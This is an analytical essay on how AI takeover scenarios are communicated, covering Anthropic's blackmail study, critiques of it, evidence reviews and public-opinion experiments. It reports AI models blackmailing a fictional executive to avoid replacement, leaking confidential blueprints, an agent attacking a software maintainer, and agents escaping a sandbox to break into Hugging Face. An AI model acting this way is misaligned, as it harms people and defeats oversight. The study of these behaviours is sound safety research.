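The organisers did discuss mechanisms elsewhere. Hendrycks emailed journalists a list of "numerous pathways" to disaster, including bioweapons, according to Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. As DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes, the Center had also published an account of Yoshua Bengio's views on how an AI might come to pursue goals that clash with people's:

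- a malicious person gives it harmful instructions
- its developers specify its goal badly
- it adopts harmful steps towards a harmless goal
- something like evolution favours selfish systems

These explain why an AI might turn against people, but not how it would win. Someone who saw only the sentence would have to imagine both the motive and the method.

The vagueness weakened the case for regulation in Congress. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down. He told Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that fear of the models wasn't enough, and that before legislating he would need someone to name the harm a law was meant to prevent. The article also describes months of conversations between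 IBM, its allies and the task force's chair, so a lack of detail may not have been the only reason he changed his mind. But his request was fair, because a legislator can't work out what to prohibit from a statement that hundreds of people can sign because it leaves out the mechanism.

The *International AI Safety Report* faced a similar problem on a larger scale, since governments helped to choose its advisers and its contributors disagreed about loss of control. It describes the disagreement without taking a side or recommending a policy. This makes it duller than Sable or AI 2027, but its caution makes it useful to advocates. García Martínez cites it to show politicians that the worry is respectable. She also quotes Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, who cited it at the 2025 Munich Security Conference as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and added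 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In the passage she quotes, he doesn't mention that some of the experts think loss of control is implausible.

### Amodei between doom and complacency

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) tries to sound neither alarmist nor complacent. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and calls the coming period a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also urges readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means the belief that disaster is inevitable and also a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He complains that some people who warned about AI put others off by sounding like preachers or science-fiction writers, and that they demanded drastic measures the evidence didn't support.

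His objection to off-putting language is about credibility, not whether the danger is real. His complaint about evidence is more serious, and Yudkowsky and Soares's critics have made it at length. His definition of doomerism also fits MIRI badly. The title of its leaders' book begins with "If", and MIRI campaigns for a halt because it thinks one could still prevent the disaster.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi attacks Amodei's passage as "an attempt to look like a sensible middle ground" when, he argues, the evidence lies mostly on one side. He says that criticising two camps equally makes a position look balanced whether or not it is. He doesn't object to every compromise in wording, since he approved, as thezvi, of the deliberate vagueness in "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's supporters could reply that he is not complacent, because he signed the extinction statement in 2023 and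 has now written some 20,000 words on the risks.

The mechanism he ends up with is close to the one in the stories he finds off-putting. The first of his five risks, which he calls autonomy risks, is that very capable AI systems develop unpredictable or misaligned goals. This is active loss of control, as in AI 2027 and the Sable story. In two of the other risks, people misuse AI. Small groups use it for biological or cyber weapons, or powerful states use it to build a global totalitarian regime. His remedies for the totalitarian risk include export controls on chips and legal limits on surveillance. A dictatorship that runs on AI would be terrible, but it isn't an AI takeover, because people would still be in charge.

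Amodei's list of five dangers may well reflect how he ranks them, but including takeover in a list also makes it easy to miss, as it was when Orpheus listed it among other threats in Washington. Quartz summarised the essay's risks as bioterror, autocracy, labour upheaval and concentrated wealth, and left out misaligned AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

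## Are laboratory demonstrations chosen for their effect on an audience?

A politician who asks what harm a law would prevent may pay more attention to something a real AI model has done than to a story or a signed statement. Researchers can provide such evidence through a demonstration, an experiment staged to show that a model can behave in a worrying way. Other people can repeat a demonstration, which they can't do with a story. But someone still chooses which behaviour to stage, and someone, often a reporter, chooses which result to put first.

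### The blackmail study

The best-known demonstration began as a detail in a safety report. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to prevent its shutdown. This attracted wide attention, and in June the company published a follow-up study of 16 models from several developers.

Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read all the emails of a fictional company and send its own without anyone's approval. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with a newer system. The researchers counted how often each model used the affair to stop him. In some versions they gave Alex a goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction, and in others they removed the goal, the threat of replacement, or both. They ran each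 version 100 times per model.

| What Alex faced | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Average of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a clash of goals | 96% | 80% | 0% | 62% |
| Replacement only | 86% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is a plain average of the published rates. The bottom row matters most to the study's argument, since it shows that the models didn't blackmail Kyle merely because they could. But the models differed greatly. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed its goal, and Llama 4 Maverick's reached 12% only after they added to the prompt.

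Anthropic says it arrived at these conditions by repeatedly rewriting the emails to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The researchers implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that any successor would agree with Kyle. According to thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the team went through hundreds of prompts. Lynch was surprised that the finished prompts then worked unchanged on other companies' models. This is good evidence that the behaviour isn't a quirk of Claude, though it doesn't make the situation any more natural.

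The company also lists reasons for caution. It thought it unlikely that any of the exact scenarios would occur in real life, and it knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way. It had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, when a real employee would usually have other options. It also suspected a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun shown in the first act should go off later. The emails mentioned the affair right beside the shutdown, so a model inclined to use all the information it was given would use the affair.

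One further test suggests how much the wording mattered. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs it stated that it was in a test 64.8% of the time, and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those runs. It stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. Anthropic infers that artificial tests may underestimate the problem. That is a fair worry, but the figures also imply that asking the question sharply reduced the total. The runs in which the model gave an answer contribute

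0.648 × 0.065 + 0.214 × 0.551 ≈ 0.16

or about 16% of all runs. Even if the model had resorted to blackmail in every remaining run, the total would be about 30%, compared with 86% or 96% when nobody asked. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does, so neither reading is secure.

### "Something to describe to policymakers"

An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that "the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers." The team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misaligned AI. Willison (2026) reproduced the remarks on his blog.

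This account is stronger evidence that demonstrations are chosen to persuade than any match between a group's story and its policy, because it comes from inside the team. But it is one person's description of a project with many contributors, and the researcher doesn't suggest that the team thought the danger was small. The company believed that the general risk would grow as businesses gave AI agents more access, and it illustrated that risk with a scene it considered improbable.

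Other people connected with the work have described its purpose differently. Lynch said that the team was publishing "to alert the AI field" before the behaviour appeared in real use, and Anthropic presents the study as an early warning that would help developers find remedies. The company released its code so that others could check and extend the experiments. In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say they want "concrete anchor points" for threat models that are otherwise abstract. One experiment can serve all these purposes. Wanting to impress a senator doesn't make a measurement wrong, but it may affect which measurement people hear about.

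The study's highest rates were for leaking documents, not for blackmail. In a second scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor and could leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared its goals. Nobody was threatening to replace Alex. All 16 models leaked the blueprints in at least some runs, and three did so in all 100. Anthropic concluded that a model doesn't need a motive of self-preservation to betray its employer. A business deciding whether to give an AI agent its files might learn more from this result than from the blackmail result.

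Nolan (2025) covered the original safety report for Fortune in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. The headline omitted that the engineer was fictional, although the summary beneath it described a fictional test. A month later, Nolan (2025) led *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* with the highest of the blackmail figures. Reporters may have preferred blackmail because Anthropic had disclosed it first, but it is also a better story, with a secret, a deadline and a machine that resists being shut down. It therefore answers, without any explanation, the sceptic's favourite objection that people could just unplug a dangerous AI.

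Within three short paragraphs, Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) connected the test with the long-standing fear of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that advanced AI would manipulate people to get its way. The next sentence reported that Anthropic was raising its safeguards to a level meant for systems that increase the risk of "catastrophic misuse". Those safeguards addressed a different danger, the misuse of AI by people, but a reader could easily have assumed that the company had tightened them because of the blackmail.

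### Did the researchers rig the scenario?

The blogger nostalgebraist called the research "deeply, offensively unserious work" and argued that the emails were obviously invented to make blackmail attractive. On this view, a language model could also tell that they were invented, and would continue the story as the setup suggested. Another critic compared the study to giving a model the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway tram kills one person instead of several, and then announcing that AI is willing to commit murder.

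Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published a defence that conceded much of this. He agreed that the setting was unrealistic and that the model was probably continuing what looked like fiction. But he didn't accept this as an excuse, because Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, honest and harmless and doesn't want a model that blackmails people whenever it seems to be in a story. He called the study an existence proof, meaning it shows that models misbehave in at least one situation. He argued that the training had failed, because some models did wrong without being told to.

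Hubinger is right that a single case, however odd, refutes the claim that safety training has removed the behaviour. But such an existence proof doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, and the public mostly heard a rate. The 96% came from a scenario that the researchers had revised to raise that rate, so it reflects their persistence as well as the model's tendencies.

Nostalgebraist's more important objection was that the study had no clear threat model. A proper one would begin with a situation that could really happen, show that it would give a model input like the emails in the test, and trace the model's response to an actual harm. "Something like this, but in real life" doesn't count if the details are too bizarre to have a real-life version. In thezvi's summary, this is the core of the dispute, though he thinks demanding a detailed threat model is usually a mistake. In his view,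 it is enough that developers meant a model to do one thing and it did the opposite. That is a good reason for engineers to study the failure, but a policymaker deciding what to regulate also needs to know how a realistic situation would lead to harm.

Nostalgebraist then built a more plausible version of the scenario, in which the company was only switching one product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model, the timetable was less rushed and the staff behaved more professionally. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but in about half it tried to obstruct the change, for example by leaking the affair to colleagues or inventing technical problems. Nostalgebraist found this much more alarming than Anthropic's results. Later, nostalgebraist removed a line in the instructions that asked the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the behaviour changed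 drastically. Lynch replied that in his team's experiments the behaviour persisted without that line. Outsiders can't easily tell which result would hold in ordinary use, but the milder scenario was more informative, though it never made headlines.

Hubinger described the research as a search that starts in artificial settings and moves towards realistic ones. Lynch and colleagues have since gone some way in that direction by testing 14 newer models in simulations. In one, a fictional founder who is closing his company gets a model to send investors a misleading figure and delete the record of a suspicious payment to himself. The model's fault is going along with a human wrongdoer, which is a long way from takeover. The researchers warn that they were deliberately looking for interesting failures, and that 20 runs per model can't show which model is worst. They also note that Anthropic has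 reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

A demonstration meant to persuade officials can also give them a reason to dismiss it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, called the AI blackmail study "irresponsible" on Fox Business (*Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*). He said that the researchers had needed more than 200 attempts to get a headline and had left blackmail as the only logical response, and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test in the year since.

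Sacks is right about the effort, which Lynch had described publicly. His claim that the AI was following a form of instruction is less convincing. Nobody instructed it to blackmail Kyle, and when the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate was still 37%, down from 96%. In the same broadcast coverage, Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, exaggerated the study by saying that every model had "burrowed into systems" it had no permission to enter. In the published experiments, the researchers had given the models access to the emails.

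### Nineteen studies and a cautious verdict

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the quality of the evidence from 19 studies, including the blackmail study. They looked for eight properties that writers on active loss of control consider necessary for it: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal, as the coin-chasing system did), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how developers score a system), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception.

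For every property that a study tested, three of the authors separately judged three kinds of validity:

- construct validity, or whether the test measures what it claims to measure
- content validity, or whether it covers the whole of that property
- external validity, or whether the result would hold outside the experiment

They rated each as reasonable, as calling for caution, or as insufficient. They labeled evidence "weakly plausible" when it supported the risk but mostly called for caution, and this was also their overall verdict on loss of control. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It gives no probability, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely.

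Uuk and colleagues judged the blackmail study weakly plausible evidence for each of agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Its highest rating was for construct validity on agency, which they judged reasonable. One author said the study reasonably measured strategic deception, another advised caution and the third rated it insufficient. This was the only one of 75 ratings on which all three differed. They also found that experiments on whether models resist shutdown rely on artificial crises, so role-playing or obedience to instructions could explain the results.

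Uuk and colleagues rated no property above weakly plausible. The evidence was especially thin for autonomous replication, which covert copying requires. Two studies pointed in opposite directions, so they called it "speculative". The Sable story depends on copies that escape and keep themselves running, while AI 2027 depends mainly on deception, for which the review found the broadest evidence. The laboratory evidence of the time therefore gave slightly more support to a story about an AI that deceives people without escaping.

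Uuk and colleagues gave priority to studies that had influenced the debate about AI safety. They acknowledge that this probably favours striking positive findings, because experiments in which nothing happens attract less attention. Of their 25 assessments, 20 supported the presence of a dangerous property and five counted against it. They point out that the bias strengthens their modest conclusion, since even evidence tilted towards alarming results supported only a verdict of "weakly plausible". This reasoning is sound for active loss of control, but they excluded passive loss of control, so their verdict has no bearing on whether people will gradually hand over decisions that they can't take back.

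Risto Uuk, the first author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. All three authors who did the rating list it among their affiliations. Readers might expect them to rate alarming studies generously, which makes their lukewarm verdict more believable. Their policy advice is closer to what such an institute would want, since they argue that weak evidence of an irreversible harm justifies more testing and monitoring. They add that regulators shouldn't neglect better-documented risks to do this.

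Uuk and colleagues also give a reason to tolerate artificial experiments. Nobody could responsibly test whether a dangerous AI would escape by giving it a real opportunity. Realistic evidence of the worst behaviours might therefore have to come from accidents.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Uuk and colleagues assessed models released up to the middle of 2025, before the accidents. Lynch and colleagues describe one involving matplotlib, a widely used software library. After the library's maintainer rejected code submitted by an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It was running on OpenClaw, a tool that gives agents broad permissions. Lynch and colleagues call the incident a real-world warning sign. As in the blackmail study, an AI put pressure on a person who stood in its way, but there was no secret and no threat of shutdown. One brief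 case is also not enough to tell how far the agent's owner had encouraged it.

The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, was more serious. In 2025 Lynch, quoted by thezvi, had said that nobody was seeing blackmail in real use because agents had limited permissions, needed human approval for their actions and ran in isolated environments. A year later, isolation had failed at a leading laboratory. After that, critics could no longer answer every demonstration by saying that AI systems don't defy their operators outside invented emails.

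The agents were pursuing a goal that people had set, a high score on a cybersecurity test, by means that nobody had authorised. This mechanism is closer to reward hacking than to the fear of replacement that the blackmail study had made famous. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable system may ignore boundaries while pursuing an ordinary task, but poor evidence that today's systems want to survive.

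Few of the people who responded publicly to the break-in made that distinction. Senator Hawley spoke of models "going rogue", which suggests a rebellion and fits active loss of control in general. Axios connected the break-in with the growing support for a slowdown. "Pacing the Frontier" did not mention the break-in, and when Nate Soares complained that the letter was vague, he gave such escapes as the mild interpretation of its phrase "emerging risks". He apparently considered the incident minor compared with the threat he wanted people to discuss.

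None of them presented the incidents mainly as a story about delegation, although the matplotlib case could support that reading. Someone had connected an agent to the outside world and given it permission to publish. In 2025, thezvi predicted that people would keep doing this because AI agents would be "too tempting, too valuable" to refuse, much as employers keep hiring people who may betray them. On that account, the danger comes partly from the agent's conduct and partly from the owner's willingness to let it act freely. A campaigner who wanted rules on what businesses may delegate to AI could use the same incident, but would have to describe the owner's decision as well as the agent's attack.

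Real incidents have the external validity that staged experiments lack, but they lack controls. Anthropic could remove the threat and the conflicting goal from its experiment and watch the blackmail stop, but nobody can rerun the July 2026 incident with a different scoring system to find out why the agents broke in. Uuk and colleagues recommend that developers monitor deployed systems and report incidents, but they warn that the worst failures might go undetected or be impossible to undo. The public hears only about incidents that somebody noticed while people could still respond.

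## Does the choice of mechanism change what people believe?

Advocates who choose a takeover story for its effect are guessing about what persuades people. Those who brief lawmakers can describe how their own meetings went, but not how the same politicians would have reacted to a different story. A proper test would give different stories to similar groups and compare whether people believe the danger is real, whether they support a policy, and how they think a takeover would happen. A story could affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, someone might sign a petition against superintelligence but remember almost nothing about the mechanism.

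### Belief that the risk is real

The closest thing to a comparison of mechanisms is *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts. It includes one argument for each side of the active–passive divide. In "competent non-aligned agents", people build capable systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control to the systems. In "loss of control via inferiority", AI becomes so much better than people at making decisions that they hand over most decisions to it, and with them control of the future.

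Nathan Young and a colleague tested these arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, and published the results in *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument that*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument and estimated the chance again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

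The most effective arguments in the poll concerned powerful people using AI to impose a future that others would hate, AI speeding up the invention of catastrophic weapons, and events moving too fast for people to make real choices. In the first two, people are still in charge, so they aren't takeover mechanisms. The agents argument and the delegation argument both came in the next group down, so there is no sign that either was more effective than the other. But the 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, so each argument had about 45 readers. At the average rates, nine of those would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so two or three people could have changed the ranking. Young and his colleague call their survey a "small and scrappy poll".

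The eleventh argument was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet it had the third-highest rating for being "compelling". One reader of the results suggested that people were simply agreeing that AI will make music. Whatever the reason, asking an audience whether a takeover story was convincing may not show whether it changed their beliefs.

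Expert opinion, which advocates often cite first, was the least persuasive argument. Another reader suggested a good explanation. Participants read that experts often put the risk between 0.4% and 5%, but their own starting estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts gave many of them a reason to worry less. In the first round, which paired each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. A story that persuades people when they read it by itself may therefore be much less persuasive in a debate.

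*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines and opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

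Reading a few catastrophic headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points among 3,000 Americans in February and 0.25 points among 4,800 Americans in June, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in June, the effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The experiment can't show which mechanism changed people's ratings, because it grouped all the catastrophic headlines together.

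Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether fear of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent sign that it does. In their May experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after correction, but the effect did not reappear in June. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. These results address only part of the critics' complaint. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs that complaint as also covering investment, the influence of technology executives and what legislators choose to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and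 regulators' attention.

A longer encounter may change beliefs more than a headline does. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one.

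Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These results suggest that people who know less about the subject are easier to persuade, but the study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk.

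How a writer tells a story also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which stories with identifiable victims raised concern slightly more than stories about statistical ones. The difference was only 0.06 on the experiment's measure of concern and, according to the analysis, arose because the identifiable stories were more vivid. An engineered plague has obvious victims, but a writer could also give a story about a gradual handover a victim, such as a patient whose doctor is no longer allowed to overrule the software.

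### Support for a policy

Some researchers who test advocacy messages conclude that advocates should stop talking about takeover. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed people four at a time. From each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

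This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call all of them compelling, but it produces only a ranking. The message in last place might still persuade many people if they hadn't just read one about their children. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average. Trippenbach and colleagues' summary describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but their detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

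Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death, their weak grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives that resembles a takeover. They think the weak grasp of exponential growth makes AI 2027 less effective, because the pace of events feels unrealistic. These are reasonable guesses drawn from research on other subjects, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

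They advise campaigning on jobs and children, then pressing for testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might stall after winning something like an age limit for chatbots. If the campaign succeeded, the public would have supported protection against AI takeover without hearing how a takeover might happen.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people reacted to messages as they heard them. In the first round, both participants who worried about catastrophe and those who didn't supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If that holds more widely, advocates don't need a persuasive takeover mechanism to win support for these measures,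 though they may need one for a more disruptive policy such as a worldwide halt.

Belief was harder to shift. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face break-in for the second round, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It makes sense that a real event would persuade people better than a prediction from an executive who sells the product. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and doesn't state how many people took part or how large the effect was, so the result still needs to be tested in an experiment.

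### Which mechanisms people already have in mind

The Hugging Face account also reminded people of films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suspects that it encouraged the comparison by acknowledging in its script that the risk sounded like Hollywood. The comparison did not stop people from taking the incident seriously, but it may have led them to imagine a machine determined to exterminate humanity, when the real agents were only trying to get a high test score.

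In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), most interviewees traced the stories that dominate public discussion of AI to science fiction. One humanities scholar added that the wonderful stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but don't make it "where the greatest risk lies". Advocates face the same temptation to favor a good story when they choose a scenario.

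Surveys suggest that the public worries more about other things than AI takeover. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 Clearer Thinking study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 to 4. Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control and job losses ranked highest. Superintelligence and "ceding of more and more control to AIs", which were separate entries, ranked lower, but both averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

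People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. If general unease about AI drives much of what people report, the choice between an escape story and a delegation story may matter less than advocates suppose.

Among people who discuss AI for a living, the choice of mechanism seems to matter more. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast between 2018 and 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The most common pessimistic mechanism for existential risk was a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no room for people,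 which appeared in 14 arguments from 12 speakers. Technology outpacing human oversight, which is closer to passive loss of control, appeared in 11 arguments.

Koçak and colleagues then looked for the points on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Claims about causes made up about 40% of the basic disagreements on existential risk, compared with the 29% expected if people had disagreed about each type of claim in proportion to how often they discussed it. Forecasts made up 26%, compared with an expected 11%. Values and current facts caused less disagreement than expected. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

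An advocate who explains a causal mechanism is therefore addressing a real source of disagreement, but may be explaining the wrong part. The optimists mainly replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and that AI, being designed by people, lacks the drives that would make it harmful. A detailed account of how an AI would make a virus addresses neither objection. These optimists were guests on one podcast, however, and ordinary listeners may have different doubts.

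Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, approached the question through 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found three continuing arguments: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge through scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development. The argument about minds could affect which takeover stories people accept. Someone who regards AI as a tool may find the idea of an AI escaping absurd. The same person has probably seen an office that can't function when its software fails, and so may accept a story about people depending too much on AI. This is also a guess about audiences, but an experiment could test it.

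### What people remember

None of these tests measured whether people remembered the mechanism. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including beliefs, support for policies and whether people signed a petition, but did not ask how the catastrophe was supposed to happen. Kestin and Soares asked about probability, confidence and priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues asked only which messages would make people act. Advocates therefore have some evidence about whether a warning works, but almost none about how it leads people to think the catastrophe would happen.

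Research on medical AI shows how to measure this. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), one group read stories, another also discussed them, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms that people named into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across more types. It was 2.329 for the control group, 2.927 for the readers and 3.701 for those who also discussed the stories. Raising 2 to each of these powers gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same variety:

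2^2.329 ≈ 5, 2^2.927 ≈ 7.6, 2^3.701 ≈ 13

Stories, and especially discussion, helped people think of more ways things could go wrong. A single vivid takeover story might instead narrow their thinking, so that everyone names the same escape scenario.

### An experiment that would compare the stories

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different takeover stories and then measured all three outcomes. In a fairly simple experiment, one group would read about an AI that escapes from its developer and seizes control, another about people gradually delegating decisions to AI until they can't take them back, and a third would read an unrelated article. The two takeover stories should be equally long and vivid and end with the same loss of control. Each should have several versions, so that one badly written story couldn't determine the result.

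After reading their stories, all participants would estimate the chance of an AI takeover and rate a list of policies, including limits on chips and rules on what a ministry may delegate. A month later, the researchers would ask them to describe in their own words how AI might take control. People who didn't know which story each participant had read would sort the answers into categories such as escape, delegation, human misuse and film plots. It would also help to ask at the start whether participants think of AI as a tool or as a mind.

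The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that people's answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.25, so that the 0.25-point effect in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment is a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap between two takeover stories would probably be smaller, perhaps a tenth. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

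2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² = 1,568 people

or 4,704 in all, slightly fewer than the 4,800 in that June experiment. If a third of them failed to return after a month, the researchers would have to start with about 7,000.

If both stories raised belief equally, advocates would lose their main justification for preferring the more dramatic one and could choose the mechanism they think is more likely. If the escape story persuaded more people but left them indifferent to rules on delegation, advocates would at least know that using it meant giving up support for those rules. And if people who had read neither story also described an escape, campaigners would have to take into account that films had publicized that mechanism before they did.

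## How far does the public record depart from a balanced one, and what would correct it?

Most people get their ideas about AI takeover from the public record, meaning published stories, reports, talks and demonstrations. Someone who has read ten accounts of an escaped AI and one of a slow handover of control may reasonably suppose that escape is the main danger, and she could be right. To judge whether the record is lopsided, she would need to know what a balanced one looks like, and people can mean different things by balance.

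### Likelihood, harm or neglect

The simplest standard for a balanced record is that each mechanism gets coverage in proportion to the chance that a takeover would happen that way. A reader could then roughly infer the odds from how often she sees each mechanism described.

Another standard is expected harm, the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort accordingly. The advice concerns effort to reduce risks, but a campaigner or an editor could apply the same rule to publicity.

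Balanced coverage is hard to define because people disagree about how bad each kind of takeover would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden strike that kills everyone accounts for 30% of possible takeovers, and gradual delegation that leaves people alive but powerless accounts for 40%. Someone who thinks the first outcome is twice as bad would weight the strike at 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and delegation at 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and so give the strike 50% more coverage. Someone who thinks the outcomes are equally bad would give delegation a third more coverage than the strike.

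Saeri and colleagues come close to supplying real numbers. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts rated dangerous capabilities and competition between developers or states most severe, both at 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

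These ratings can't show how much coverage each takeover mechanism deserves. "Dangerous capabilities" includes misuse by people, misaligned AI and accidents. The top grade on the severity scale starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a terrible pandemic and the permanent loss of human control can get the same score. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same harm.

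A campaigner might instead ask which threat is most neglected, meaning where one more article would add most to what people already know. The answer depends on what everyone else has published. A writer who followed this standard might write only about gradual delegation for a year and thereby make the record as a whole more balanced. It would therefore be unfair to demand that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give every mechanism its own chapter, since the imbalance is in the full range of material available to readers.

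### A model of selection

Suppose that a takeover happens, and let p be the chance that it happens by a particular mechanism. Let q be the chance that someone who thinks of that mechanism publicizes it. If people think of each mechanism about as often as its probability warrants, its share of the public record is

share = pq ÷ (the sum of pq over all mechanisms)

The numbers below are invented. In the third mechanism, many separate systems gradually stop serving people's purposes without any agreement between them.

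| Mechanism | p | q | p × q | Share of the record |
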